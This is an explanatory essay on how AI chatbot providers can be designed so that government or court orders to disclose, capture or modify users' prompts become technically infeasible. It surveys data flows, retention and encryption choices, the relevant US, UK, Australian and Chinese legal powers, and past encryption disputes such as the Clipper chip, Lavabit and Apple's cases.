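# Designing AI deployments so that compelled surveillance use is technically infeasible

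## What makes a surveillance demand technically infeasible

Surveillance use of an AI service is compelled when an authority, usually a government or a court, orders the company that runs the service to let it be used to watch people. Most chatbots are open to such orders because they are hosted, meaning the model runs on servers that the company (the provider) owns or rents. Each question, or prompt, travels to those servers over the internet, and the provider can normally read both the prompt and the answer. Engineers can build a service so that the provider cannot carry out some of these orders even if it wants to, but no design will block the others, which the provider can only refuse.

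A surveillance demand can have either of two aims. An authority may want to read what people tell an AI, such as their symptoms, debts or plans. Or it may want to use the AI to watch people who may never have used it, for instance by having a model sort through intercepted messages. Protecting users' text helps against the first aim but does almost nothing against the second.

### Four kinds of demand

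- Compelled disclosure is an order to hand over records that already exist. In the first known federal search warrant to OpenAI for user data, which Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, analysed, US investigators asked which ChatGPT account had entered particular prompts that a suspect had described to an undercover agent.
- Compelled capture is an order to start recording what the provider was not recording, as when a court tells it to begin logging a business customer whose prompts it has never stored.
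- Compelled modification is an order to change the software so that someone can read the data. In February 2025, as Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025), in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, recount, reports emerged that the British government had ordered Apple to open its users' encrypted backups.
- Compelled service is an order to supply the model itself for surveillance of third parties. The mass surveillance of Americans was one of the issues in the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, mentions.

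A system can block one of these demands and remain wide open to another. Some demands are legitimate, and a provider that cannot read chats cannot comply with those either. The ChatGPT warrant, for example, came out of an investigation into websites hosting child sexual abuse material, and Pfefferkorn thought it was properly scoped, despite worrying a good deal about what may follow it.

In *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026), a technologist says that what a government can get through a disclosure demand depends on whether the company collects the data, whether it retains the data, and whether it stores the data in a way that links it to a particular user. All three are design decisions.

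### Where a prompt is readable

Encryption turns readable text (plaintext) into scrambled text (ciphertext) that only the holder of a secret key can turn back. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* distinguishes three states of data. Data in transit is moving over a network, where TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses, protects it. Data at rest is on a disk, where storage encryption protects it. Data in use is in a computer's memory while a program works on it, and it has traditionally been plaintext there.

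Suppose someone types a question about a medical symptom into a chatbot app. Providers seldom publish the whole route the question takes, but several have described parts of it, which together look roughly like this.

1. On the phone the text is readable, to the user, to the app, and to anyone else holding the unlocked phone.
2. On the way to the provider it is ciphertext. The owner of the café's wifi and the internet carriers see that a message went by, and not what it contained.
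3. At the edge of the provider's network a machine undoes the TLS encryption, and the text is readable again. That machine may belong to another company: OpenAI uses Cloudflare's network for this step on the American and European regional addresses of its API, the interface through which businesses use its models. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a 2024 account of a system for running AI on protected servers, gives the example of a load balancer (a machine that spreads requests over many servers) that ends up logging thousands of requests wholesale while engineers are fixing a fault.
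4. A front-end server prepares the request. At Anthropic this machine turns the prompt into tokens, the numbered fragments of words on which a language model operates. Tokens look opaque but are not encrypted. Anyone with the model's vocabulary list can turn them back into the sentence.
5. On the inference server, where the model runs, the tokens and the numbers computed from them sit in the memory of the machine and its GPUs. Without special hardware, the operating system and any administrator with enough privileges can read them. OpenAI may also keep some of these intermediate numbers, encrypted, on the GPU machine for up to 24 hours, so that it need not recompute them.
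6. A safety classifier, a program that scores text for signs of misuse, has to read the text in order to score it.
7. The log is where the text starts to last. By default OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs for its API may contain prompts, responses and the classifier's results, and the company keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it. Some features store whole conversations until the customer deletes them.
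8. Backups copy whatever the logs and databases hold, and sometimes more. Apple's example is an administrator who rescues data from a live server during an outage and copies users' text by accident.

A prompt is reliably out of reach of a surveillance demand only between the user's phone and the provider's edge servers. Disk encryption protects the log and the backup if someone steals the drive, but a provider that holds the key can decrypt them for a court. If the model calls an outside tool, the text it sends falls under another company's retention rules.

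### Why end-to-end encryption does not shut the provider out

Messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp solved a similar problem with end-to-end encryption. The sender's phone encrypts each message, the recipient's phone decrypts it, and the company relays the ciphertext without having the key. It seems natural to ask for the same in a chatbot.

Even with perfect end-to-end encryption, a chatbot provider receives the plaintext of a chat because it is the intended recipient. WhatsApp carries messages between two people, whereas a chatbot provider "operates one end of the conversation", as *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) puts it. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* pointed out that encrypting the data in transit leaves OpenAI with sensitive information that it could share with law enforcement.

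Giving the model ciphertext would not work either. Knodel and colleagues point out that, by the mathematical definition of secure encryption, the model would get nothing meaningful from it and could give no useful answer. Fully homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted, but the cryptographer Matthew Green, in Cryptography Engineering's *Let’s talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*, judged it workable only for very small models that a phone could run anyway.

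That leaves two ways to keep the provider out. One is to run a smaller model on the user's own device. The other is to put the endpoint of the encryption inside an enclave, a hardware-isolated part of the server whose memory is meant to be unreadable to the server's operator. Meta announced an enclave-based mode for WhatsApp's chatbot in May 2026.

### From promise to inability

Most providers that don't use such designs still protect their users' text. These protections differ in what it takes to undo them.

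The weakest protection against a surveillance demand is a promise. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI uses that word for its commitment not to store eligible business customers' prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. Outsiders generally cannot check such a promise. Apple adds that the provider often has no lasting way to enforce it on itself, since the next version of the software may log more than the last.

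A contractual promise gives the customer a remedy if the provider breaks it, but a court issuing an order is not a party to the contract. Contracts can also include exceptions. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and it reserves the right to withdraw particular models from the arrangement for particular customers with written notice.

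A provider that could comply with a demand may still refuse, or make the authority prove its case first. Under its policy for American police, OpenAI (2026) discloses the content of chats only for a valid warrant or its equivalent, except in emergencies, and the request must identify the account unambiguously. Such positions hold only as long as no court overrules them, but Pfefferkorn thinks they matter because they set expectations before the courts have settled the law.

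Google is the standard example of a company that became unable to comply with a surveillance demand. Police used "geofence" warrants to ask it for everyone whose phone had been in a certain area at a certain time. Once Google began to comply, Pfefferkorn writes, these grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data and could no longer answer them.

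Judges notice whether a company cannot comply with a demand or is unwilling to. In January 2025, OpenAI was resisting a request to preserve its chat logs, including chats that users had deleted, from news publishers suing it over copyright. The magistrate judge asked the company "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not" (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy law. Neither was a technical obstacle, and in May she ordered it to keep the logs.

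### The definition and its four qualifiers

A demand is technically infeasible when the provider cannot carry it out with the system as built, within a stated cost, and without making a change that others would notice. A claim of infeasibility is hard to test if it leaves any part of this definition unspecified.

Whether a surveillance demand is technically infeasible depends on who would carry it out. A provider may be locked out of data that someone else can reach, such as the company that decrypts traffic at the edge, the owner of the data centre, the maker of the chip, or a police officer with the user's phone. The parties to consider can also change while a system keeps its name. Apple first ran Private Cloud Compute in its own data centres, then announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some of the work would run on Google's cloud, so a second company's premises now have to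 be considered.

Cost comes in because almost nothing is impossible outright. Good encryption rests on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve in a useful amount of time, and this is about as strong as the word "cannot" gets. Hardware protection rests on something softer. For its own servers Apple claims that an attack at scale would be "prohibitively expensive and likely to be discovered". Mere inconvenience is weaker still. In the copyright case, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), an account by a law firm, the court held that it was too early to weigh whether the burden was proportionate, and preservation went on in the meantime. (The provider pays a price of its own for inability. Meta's protected mode forgets each conversation when the user leaves it, and Meta cannot train on what it cannot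 read.)

*AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption* points out that nobody can force a provider to disclose data it cannot access, but a court or legislature might force it to undermine the protection for future conversations. A provider that cannot read last month's chats might therefore still be made to read next month's, and ruling that out is much harder.

Some demands are infeasible only in the sense that the provider cannot comply without a visible change. On an ordinary cloud service, the provider can add a line of logging code and no user or researcher will be able to tell. If users' devices connect only to servers whose software is on a public list, the provider has to publish the altered software before using it. It can still carry out the order, but not in secret, and secrecy is probably most of what many authorities wanted.

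### Two test cases

A provider that deletes its logs after 30 days cannot disclose the text if an order arrives on day 40, provided that the deletion also reached the backups. If the order arrives on day 20, the provider still has the text and must hand it over. An authority that knows the schedule can also prevent the deletion. OpenAI will preserve a user's data for 90 days when an American agency makes a valid request, and for another 90 if the agency asks. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, observes that such requests "quietly defeat" both the delete button and the temporary-chat setting.

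In the copyright case, Wang ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to keep all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted", whether a user or a privacy law called for the deletion. The order covered the free and most paid versions of ChatGPT, as well as ordinary API customers. It applied until 26 September, and in October the company still held data from April to September, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). OpenAI could comply by ceasing to delete logs, without putting a new app on anyone's phone. Users could find out because the order was public and OpenAI posted a notice about it. A 30-day deletion schedule therefore makes it infeasible to disclose text that has already expired, but it doesn't protect later text, because a company can be ordered to stop deleting and can do so without any change that users would see in the product.

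The same order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had never stored their text and so had nothing to preserve. This is good evidence that not keeping records protects against disclosure, but weaker evidence than it seems that it protects against capture, since these customers' prompts still passed through OpenAI's servers in readable form and Wang had not ordered the company to start recording them.

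A provider also cannot hand over readable chats if it never held the key. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, Confer, a chatbot from Signal founder Moxie Marlinspike, encrypts conversations with a key that the user's device generates and stores. An order to such a provider for stored chats would yield only ciphertext, no matter when it arrived, and no later order could change that for conversations already encrypted.

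Whether a provider can capture prompts depends on where the model runs. If the provider encrypts saved history with the user's key but processes prompts on an ordinary server, it can still copy each prompt as it arrives. To protect live conversations, the design also needs to run the model in an enclave or on the user's device.

Modification is the harder problem because the provider usually also writes the app. Knodel and colleagues note that a provider can set up its app to send out plaintext copies without any action by the user, and that an average user would struggle to detect it. They expect experts to detect this far more easily in a popular, closely studied app. The protection that a missing key gives against modification therefore depends mostly on how likely someone is to notice an update that sends out plaintext.

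Neither design prevents compelled service. An agency that wants a model to sort intercepted messages supplies the messages itself, so it needs no user's chats, logs or keys. Green worries about a related case, in which police question a personal AI agent that already has access to its owner's mail and files, asking things such as "do you think maybe they're cheating on their taxes?" He argues that once such an agent is on the phone, it no longer matters whether the model runs locally or on protected hardware, only who may talk to it. That seems slightly too strong, since an agent built to answer only its owner would have to be modified first, and a designer can at least make an ordered modification visible. If the provider already sells the model to the agency, the agency can use it without any modification for the designer to make visible.

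## Listing the demands a deployment must withstand

A deployment can withstand particular orders but not compulsion in general, so a designer or auditor starts by listing the orders the provider could plausibly receive. Each entry should state the legal power, who may use it, what data it covers, whether the provider may tell anyone about the order, and whether the power can force the provider to record something new or write new software.

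The simplest demand on the list is a warrant, issued by a judge at the request of the police, for one user's chats over the past six months. It covers prompts, answers and uploaded files. The judge can forbid the provider to tell the user, but the provider does not have to record anything further or change its software. To test a design against this demand, an auditor could give a mock warrant to the engineer with the widest access in the company and see what that person can produce in two weeks. The design fails if the result includes readable chats.

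The exercise is worth repeating for every other company that handles readable text. Moving the servers abroad seldom helps. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to US jurisdiction has to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored.

### Orders for records that already exist

The weakest American power is the subpoena, which a prosecutor or grand jury can usually issue without asking a judge. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on what online services may and must disclose, lets investigators use one to get basic account details such as a name, an address, payment information and connection times. With a court order they can get further records about the account, but not what the user wrote. For that they need a warrant, which requires probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. (The text of the Act still allows weaker process for some older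 messages. A federal appeals court found that unconstitutional in 2010, and the large providers have insisted on warrants since.)

An agency can issue a preservation demand without a judge's approval. The demand requires a provider to keep an account's data while the agency applies for a warrant. In its guidance, the Justice Department tells investigators not to use these demands for records that do not exist yet, so they can prevent a provider from deleting data but cannot require it to start logging.

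In terrorism and counterintelligence cases, the FBI can issue a national security letter without a judge's approval. The FBI can use it to get the user's name, address, length of service and billing records, but not their chats. The letter normally comes with a ban on disclosing it.

It is unsettled whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it for "electronic communication services", which let people send and receive messages, and "remote computing services", which store or process data for the public. A chatbot looks like a remote computing service. But the Act protects the contents such a service holds only if the provider has no right to access them for purposes beyond storage and processing, and a company that trains new models on its users' chats arguably has another purpose. The statute behind national security letters covers only communication services,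 so it is even less clear whether it applies to chatbots. Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* reports that one Senate bill, S. 3893, would rewrite parts of the wider communications privacy law to cover more kinds of service provider.

This uncertainty is mostly bad for users. If the Act does not apply, investigators can still serve an ordinary search warrant or grand jury subpoena, but the Act does not limit what the provider may disclose. The Fourth Amendment, the constitutional rule against unreasonable searches, may fill the gap, but lawyers disagree about how far it protects text that people give to a company. A cautious designer would therefore plan for the powers to apply without relying on the safeguards.

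### How often governments ask

OpenAI received 13 government requests for the content of chats in the second half of 2024. In the second half of 2025 it received 75, and disclosed data in response to 62 of them, covering 84 accounts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 for January to June 2026, along with 620 requests for non-content data and 28 emergency requests. Content requests have grown about elevenfold in eighteen months, though they remain few for a company with over a billion weekly users.

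Anthropic reported much lower numbers for July to December 2025. It received two content requests, covering eight accounts, and supplied data for both. It received 20 non-content requests and supplied data for seven. It also received seven preservation requests, covering 29 accounts.

The ChatGPT warrant that became public in October 2025 was probably not the first to reach OpenAI, though it was the first that outsiders found, since the company had already disclosed data in response to ten content requests by the end of 2024. Unusually, it started with prompts and sought the account behind them, which a provider can find only by searching across its users. Such searches and ordinary one-account warrants both belong on the list, because a system that can retrieve chats only one account at a time may be unable to run the search but still able to comply with the ordinary warrant.

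National security demands are much harder to count because American law lets companies publish the number they receive only in broad ranges. OpenAI reports 0–249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reports 0–99 for all of 2024. Both ranges begin at zero, so outsiders can't tell whether either company received any in those periods.

### Civil discovery and the 20 million chats

The government reports leave out private litigants, who have obtained far more chats than any police force is known to have obtained. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery, and a judge can enforce the demand even if no one suspects a crime. A litigant can also subpoena a provider that isn't a party to the suit, although courts generally read the Stored Communications Act as forbidding a service to release messages that way. OpenAI (2026) promises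 to notify users before disclosing anything in a civil case, "where legally possible and appropriate".

In *New York Times v. OpenAI*, the provider is the defendant. The newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often the model reproduced their articles. In May 2025, the court first ordered OpenAI to stop deleting chats. OpenAI objected that a few deleted chats could hardly matter when it was already keeping "tens of billions of conversations", as the court recorded in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the company's objections and, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, suggested that OpenAI's own user agreement allowed it to retain data for a legal process. TechRound reported that when the general order ended that September, OpenAI still had to keep data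 linked to more than 90 websites that the plaintiffs had flagged.

The dispute then turned from whether OpenAI had to keep the chats to which ones it had to hand over. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025. They then asked the court for 120 million, and eventually accepted the company's offer of 20 million. OpenAI expected to search the sample and produce only the chats that matched. The publishers estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of conversations were particularly relevant to their claims, which would be 200 to 1,200 chats in a sample of 20 million.

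In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed. She later explained that even chats without copied articles were relevant, because they bore on OpenAI's defence. OpenAI objected that deleting names and numbers does little to protect someone who has described their finances or immigration status at length. That seems right, but Judge Stein affirmed the orders in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* confirms that the company complied, with controls meant to stop the plaintiffs from copying irrelevant material. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

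The 20 million ChatGPT conversations that the New York Times demanded came from consumer accounts between December 2022 and November 2024. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) states that the demand did not affect business and API customers.

OpenAI had also argued a kind of technical infeasibility. It compresses old chats and moves them to offline storage, where only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable. It told the court that finding every mention of a newspaper would require decompressing and processing billions of conversations. This was an objection to the amount of work, and the parties resolved it by agreeing on a sample.

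In July 2026 the publishers, filing as News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They allege that an employee's second deposition revealed searches of the kind the company had said it could not do. They also accuse it of deleting logs after the preservation order and of redacting the 20 million chats until they were unusable. These are one side's allegations, and Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026) noted that by the middle of that month Wang had only asked for a briefing schedule. Still, a provider that tells a court it cannot do something should expect opposing lawyers to question its engineers under oath, and should write its claims of infeasibility with that in mind.

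### Orders to start recording

The main American power for live interception is the wiretap order. A judge grants it for up to 30 days at a time, and investigators must explain why ordinary methods have failed or would fail. The provider must then give the technical help needed to intercept the communications "unobtrusively and with a minimum of interference". For a chatbot, this could plausibly mean copying prompts that the system would otherwise discard.

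Police have sometimes tried to get the same result with an ordinary warrant. In New Jersey they wanted Facebook to pass on users' new messages every 15 minutes for 30 days, and in 2023 the state's supreme court held that they needed a wiretap order.

The law is less clear about how much a company must re-engineer its product for a wiretap. In 2003 a federal appeals court held that a lower court should not have let the FBI listen to conversations through a car's built-in assistance system, because the tap disabled the service and so caused more than minimal interference. That reasoning would do little to protect the maker of a voice assistant that could go on working normally while someone listened. A 1994 law requires phone companies to build networks that the police can tap, but it exempts "information services", a category that probably includes chatbots.

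Civil courts can occasionally order new recording as well. In 2007, film studios were suing TorrentSpy, a search site for shared files that had chosen not to log its visitors. A federal magistrate judge in California held that data passing through the server's working memory counted as stored information, and ordered the site to start saving it. The ruling concerned connection records, not private conversations, and it does not bind other judges. It is still the most troublesome precedent on the list for a provider with zero data retention, because it shows that never storing data may not be a sufficient defense.

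Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) operates on a larger scale. It let intelligence agencies target foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each one. A special court approved the rules once a year, and the Attorney General or the Director of National Intelligence sent directives to companies. Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* describes these directives as compulsory legal process.

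Section 702 of FISA lapsed on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continues. Existing directives stay binding until they expire, and the court can still hold a company in contempt for ignoring one (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). Collection can continue until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). In November, intelligence officials asked Congress to restore the section. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to do so in the annual defence bill (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). Without a renewal, the agencies will generally need a separate order for each target under an older part of FISA.

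Section 702 should stay on the list meanwhile, partly because it defines a provider so broadly. In 2024 Congress extended the definition to service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes and restaurants. Critics argued that this could dramatically expand surveillance, CyberScoop reported. An AI company and the owner of the building that houses its servers both seem to fit the definition, but no public ruling has settled the question. S. 3893 would narrow the definition again.

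A directive can demand all the "information, facilities, or assistance" the government needs to acquire the communications, and the provider must keep it secret. The statute does not specify whether rewriting a product counts as assistance.

### Orders to change the software

American prosecutors who want new software have turned to the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other orders. In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to make a telephone company help install a device that recorded dialled numbers. The justices stressed that the company was closely connected to the matter, that the burden was slight, and that the FBI could not manage without its help. Writing code to defeat one's own security is a heavier burden, and the government dropped its 2016 case against Apple before an appeals court could rule on it. It is therefore uncertain whether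 the Act can compel an AI provider to modify its system, and the outcome could depend on how much work the order requires. A provider would be in a stronger position to resist if compliance took months of engineering than if it only required switching on an unused logging feature.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister, with the approval of a judicial commissioner, give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice. The notice requires the operator to build and maintain the means of complying with later warrants, which can include removing encryption that the operator applied. The obligation must be proportionate and technically feasible, but it applies before there is any particular suspect. The operator may not reveal the notice without permission. The reported order to Apple was a notice of this type.

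The Act defines telecommunications operators broadly enough to include foreign companies with British users. The definition probably also covers chatbot providers, at least those whose chatbots store or carry messages, though this hasn't been publicly tested. Amendments in 2024 also let ministers require selected operators to give advance notice of certain technical changes, which could let the government object before a provider introduces stronger encryption.

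Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 is clearer about who it covers, which is anyone who provides an electronic service with at least one user in Australia. Police and intelligence chiefs can issue a technical assistance notice, which requires a company to use capabilities it already has. The Attorney-General, with the communications minister's agreement, can issue a technical capability notice, which requires the company to build a new capability. Disclosing either kind of notice can be a crime.

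Under the Act, neither notice may require a company to introduce a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects a whole class of technology, including any new ability to decrypt. The Act does allow a weakness aimed at a particular target if it does not endanger other people's security. A provider that runs identical software for every user, and cannot single one out, can therefore argue that any weakness would have to be systemic. That argument is much weaker if the provider can send a special version to one customer.

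China is an example of a state with few judicial limits. Its National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and keep it secret. The Counter-Terrorism Law requires internet companies to provide technical interfaces and help with decryption, and the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep certain logs for at least six months. None of these duties depends on an independent judge approving each demand. The wording is broad enough to cover an AI provider and nearly anything an agency might ask of it.

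A provider can refuse a foreign state's demand. OpenAI's policy, for example, is to accept only legal process "consistent with international human rights laws, principles, and norms". But refusing is much easier for a company without staff, servers or customers in the country, so the entry for a foreign state should record which of these the provider has there.

### The powers against the four kinds of demand

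Few of the powers clearly cover compelled service, because they exist to help an authority obtain communications, not to analyse what it already holds. An agency that wants the model would more likely buy access to it, or in the United States might try the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defence. Where an entry in the table is "unsettled", it is prudent to test the design as though the answer were yes.

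| Power and issuer | Disclosure | Capture | Modification | Service | Secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US subpoena (prosecutor or grand jury) | Account details | No | No | No | Sometimes |
| US warrant for stored data (judge) | Chats and files | No | No | No | If a judge orders it |
| US preservation demand (agency) | No, but stops deletion | No | No | No | Often, at the agency's request |
| US civil discovery (litigant, enforced by a judge) | Chats and files | Can stop deletion; new logging in one 2007 case | Not established | No | Usually not |
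| US wiretap order (judge) | No | Yes | Unsettled beyond the help interception needs | No | Yes |
| National security letter (FBI) | Account details; reach over chatbots unsettled | No | No | No | Usually |
| Section 702 directive (Attorney General or Director of National Intelligence) | Yes, for foreign targets abroad | Yes, for the same targets | Unsettled | No clear basis | Yes |
| All Writs Act order (federal judge) | In support of another order | In support of another order | Unsettled | Untested | If sealed |
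| UK technical capability notice (minister and judicial commissioner) | With a separate warrant | Capability now, use with a warrant | Yes, if feasible and proportionate | No clear basis | Yes |
| Australian assistance and capability notices (agency head or Attorney-General) | With a separate warrant where one is normally needed | Limited | Yes, short of a systemic weakness | Untested | Yes |
| Chinese security laws (security agencies) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |

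## Lessons from disputes over access to encrypted systems

Courts have tested few of these powers on chatbots, but governments have used them, or versions of them, on phone companies, email services and Apple for more than thirty years. Most of the disputes concerned exceptional access, a built-in way for authorities to read data that is otherwise encrypted. Several companies said they were unable to comply, and how well that answer worked depended mostly on what the company still held when the order arrived.

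### The Clipper chip and the wiretap law of 1994

In 1993 the Clinton administration asked makers of secure telephones to adopt the Clipper chip, a tamper-resistant chip with a secret cipher from the National Security Agency (NSA). Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy, an arrangement known as key escrow. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, by the cryptographer Matt Blaze, describes the mechanism. Before an encrypted call could begin, the two chips exchanged a "Law Enforcement Access Field", which contained the key to that call, encrypted with the chip's escrowed key. Police with a wiretap order could record the call, obtain both halves of the chip's key, decrypt the field and use the key inside it to decrypt the call.

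The escrow scheme only worked if chips would not communicate without a genuine law enforcement access field. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's escrowed key, so it could not fully check the field and relied on a 16-bit checksum, a short number used to detect errors. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that a user could try random fields until one passed. Because there are only 65,536 possible checksums, the search took less than an hour on average. The user could then encrypt messages with the NSA's cipher, and the police could not recover the key from the field.

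NIST (1994), the federal standards agency, replied that key escrow still met its basic design objective and that the private sector was free not to use it. Few companies used it, and the government gave up on the Clipper chip within a few years. The flaw Blaze found let users lock the police out. It is better evidence that secret designs hide mistakes than that backdoors let criminals in, though people often cite Clipper as proof of the latter. According to Signal's president, Whittaker (2024), in *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, Blaze found the flaw only months after the specification came out.

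In 1994, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires phone companies to build networks the police can tap. However, a carrier does not have to decrypt a customer's communications unless it provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. A carrier that supplies encryption but keeps no key therefore only has to give the police ciphertext.

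This is about as close as American law comes to making inability to comply a statutory defence. It is narrow, since it covers only carriers and limits only what CALEA itself requires. Congress could repeal it.

### Lavabit and Signal

In June 2013 the FBI obtained an order for the metadata (who wrote to whom, and when) of one customer of Lavabit, a small American email service. The customer was Edward Snowden, who had just leaked NSA documents to the press. Lavabit encrypted paying customers' stored mail with keys that depended on their passwords, so its owner, Ladar Levison, could not read it. But passwords and new messages travelled to his servers over TLS, and a single private key protected those connections for all of Lavabit's roughly 400,000 users.

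When Levison resisted, the court ordered him to hand over that key. He had offered to write code that would collect only the one customer's metadata, but prosecutors turned him down. He delivered the key as eleven pages of tiny print. The judge then fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable file. He did so two days later and closed the company the day after that. An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014, mainly because he had not raised his objections in time. Whether the government may demand a key that exposes every user is therefore still unsettled.

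In the first half of 2016, a federal grand jury in Virginia subpoenaed Open Whisper Systems, which then developed the Signal app, for information about two phone numbers. Prosecutors wanted names, addresses, payment details and IP address logs, among other things. One of the numbers had no Signal account. For the other, the company produced only the time the user created the account and the date it last connected to Signal's servers.

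Signal had nothing else to hand over because its servers kept no messages, contact lists or group memberships, and no record of who had written to whom. The subpoena came with a gag order. Lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union got most of the order lifted, and the company published the papers that October.

The Signal case shows that a company can comply with compelled disclosure and hand over almost no data, because a subpoena reaches only records that exist. It did not test compelled capture or modification, since nothing in the published papers suggests that prosecutors asked a court to make Signal start logging or change its app. Some accounts overstate the result by describing it as a victory over the government.

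### Apple and the San Bernardino iPhone

In December 2015 a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered one attacker's work iPhone but could not unlock it. Apple had already handed over the phone's iCloud backups, for which it held the keys, but the newest was from about six weeks before the attack. The data on the phone itself was harder to get because the phone encrypted its storage with a key that depended on the passcode, slowed repeated guesses, and might erase everything after ten wrong ones.

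In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple, under the All Writs Act, to write a version of the iPhone's software without its limits on passcode guessing, so that the FBI could use a computer to try every passcode on a locked phone. Apple could not read the data on the phone, but it could write the software, and the phone would have accepted it because Apple held the key used to sign iPhone software. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks.

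Apple mostly argued that complying would be burdensome and dangerous. It said that doing so would weaken the encryption on all its phones, as Matthew Green recalls in *Three questions about Apple, encryption, and the U.K*, while the government insisted that it wanted access to only one phone. The day before the hearing, prosecutors told the court that an outside party had offered another way in, and a week later they dropped the case. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that an FBI unit had begun asking its outside vendors for help only days before prosecutors told the court that they needed Apple.

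The case showed that a government may be able to get into a device even when the company that made it cannot. The FBI got into the phone by paying someone to break it.

### Britain's order to Apple

Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud storage, creates the encryption keys on the user's own devices. Martin (2026) explains in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that Apple never holds these keys, so it cannot read the data even when it receives a lawful request. In early 2025 the British government gave Apple a technical capability notice. According to the Washington Post, the government demanded a blanket ability to view encrypted material, not help with a particular account.

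That February, Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain. Apple lists ten kinds of data that lost the option of end-to-end encryption there, including backups, photos and notes. Another fifteen, such as health data and saved passwords, remained end-to-end encrypted by default, as did iMessage and FaceTime.

Apple could not switch the setting off for people who already had it, so it said it would give them a period to do so themselves if they wanted to keep using their accounts. In late November 2026 it had still not set a deadline, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). The notice therefore made the setting unavailable to future customers, but users who had turned it on before the notice arrived seem to have kept their keys for almost two years.

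Green argues that it would have been very hard for Apple to comply in secret for Britain alone, because a British version of iCloud that worked differently from the American one would have prompted experts to take it apart to find out why. He saw only a few options for Apple: fight in court, withdraw the feature, or leave the country.

In August 2025 the US Director of National Intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a way to access Americans' data. In October the Financial Times reported a new order, apparently limited to British users. The tribunal hearing the case dismissed Apple's first legal challenge because of "a change of circumstances", and Apple brought a second in July 2026. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* describes a parallel claim by campaigners, which the same tribunal is hearing.

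The government had refused to confirm that any notice existed, but on 19 November 2026 the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), rejected that position and confirmed that Apple had received one. They inferred that officials had authorised the briefings behind the press reports, and thought an enemy could learn little from official confirmation. The content of the notice remains secret. The judges have not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, and expect to hear that question in the first half of 2027. Apple argues, among other things, that the Act does not let ministers regulate what security a company offers its customers.

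A government spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability" to help investigators. On that view, the law should stop companies that can help from becoming unable to do so. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to settle the matter by redesigning a product.

### The argument of "Keys Under Doormats"

*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015) is the best-known case against exceptional access. Its fifteen authors, all cryptographers and security researchers, included Blaze and Green. They examined what would happen if engineers tried to build such access, and set aside whether the police should have it.

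1. Good systems throw keys away. With forward secrecy, each conversation gets a temporary key that both devices delete afterwards, so a thief who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. An access scheme has to keep some way of recovering old keys, and the thief could use it too.
2. Many systems use one key both to hide a message and to prove that nobody has altered it. Anyone who receives the key in order to read the message could also forge one.
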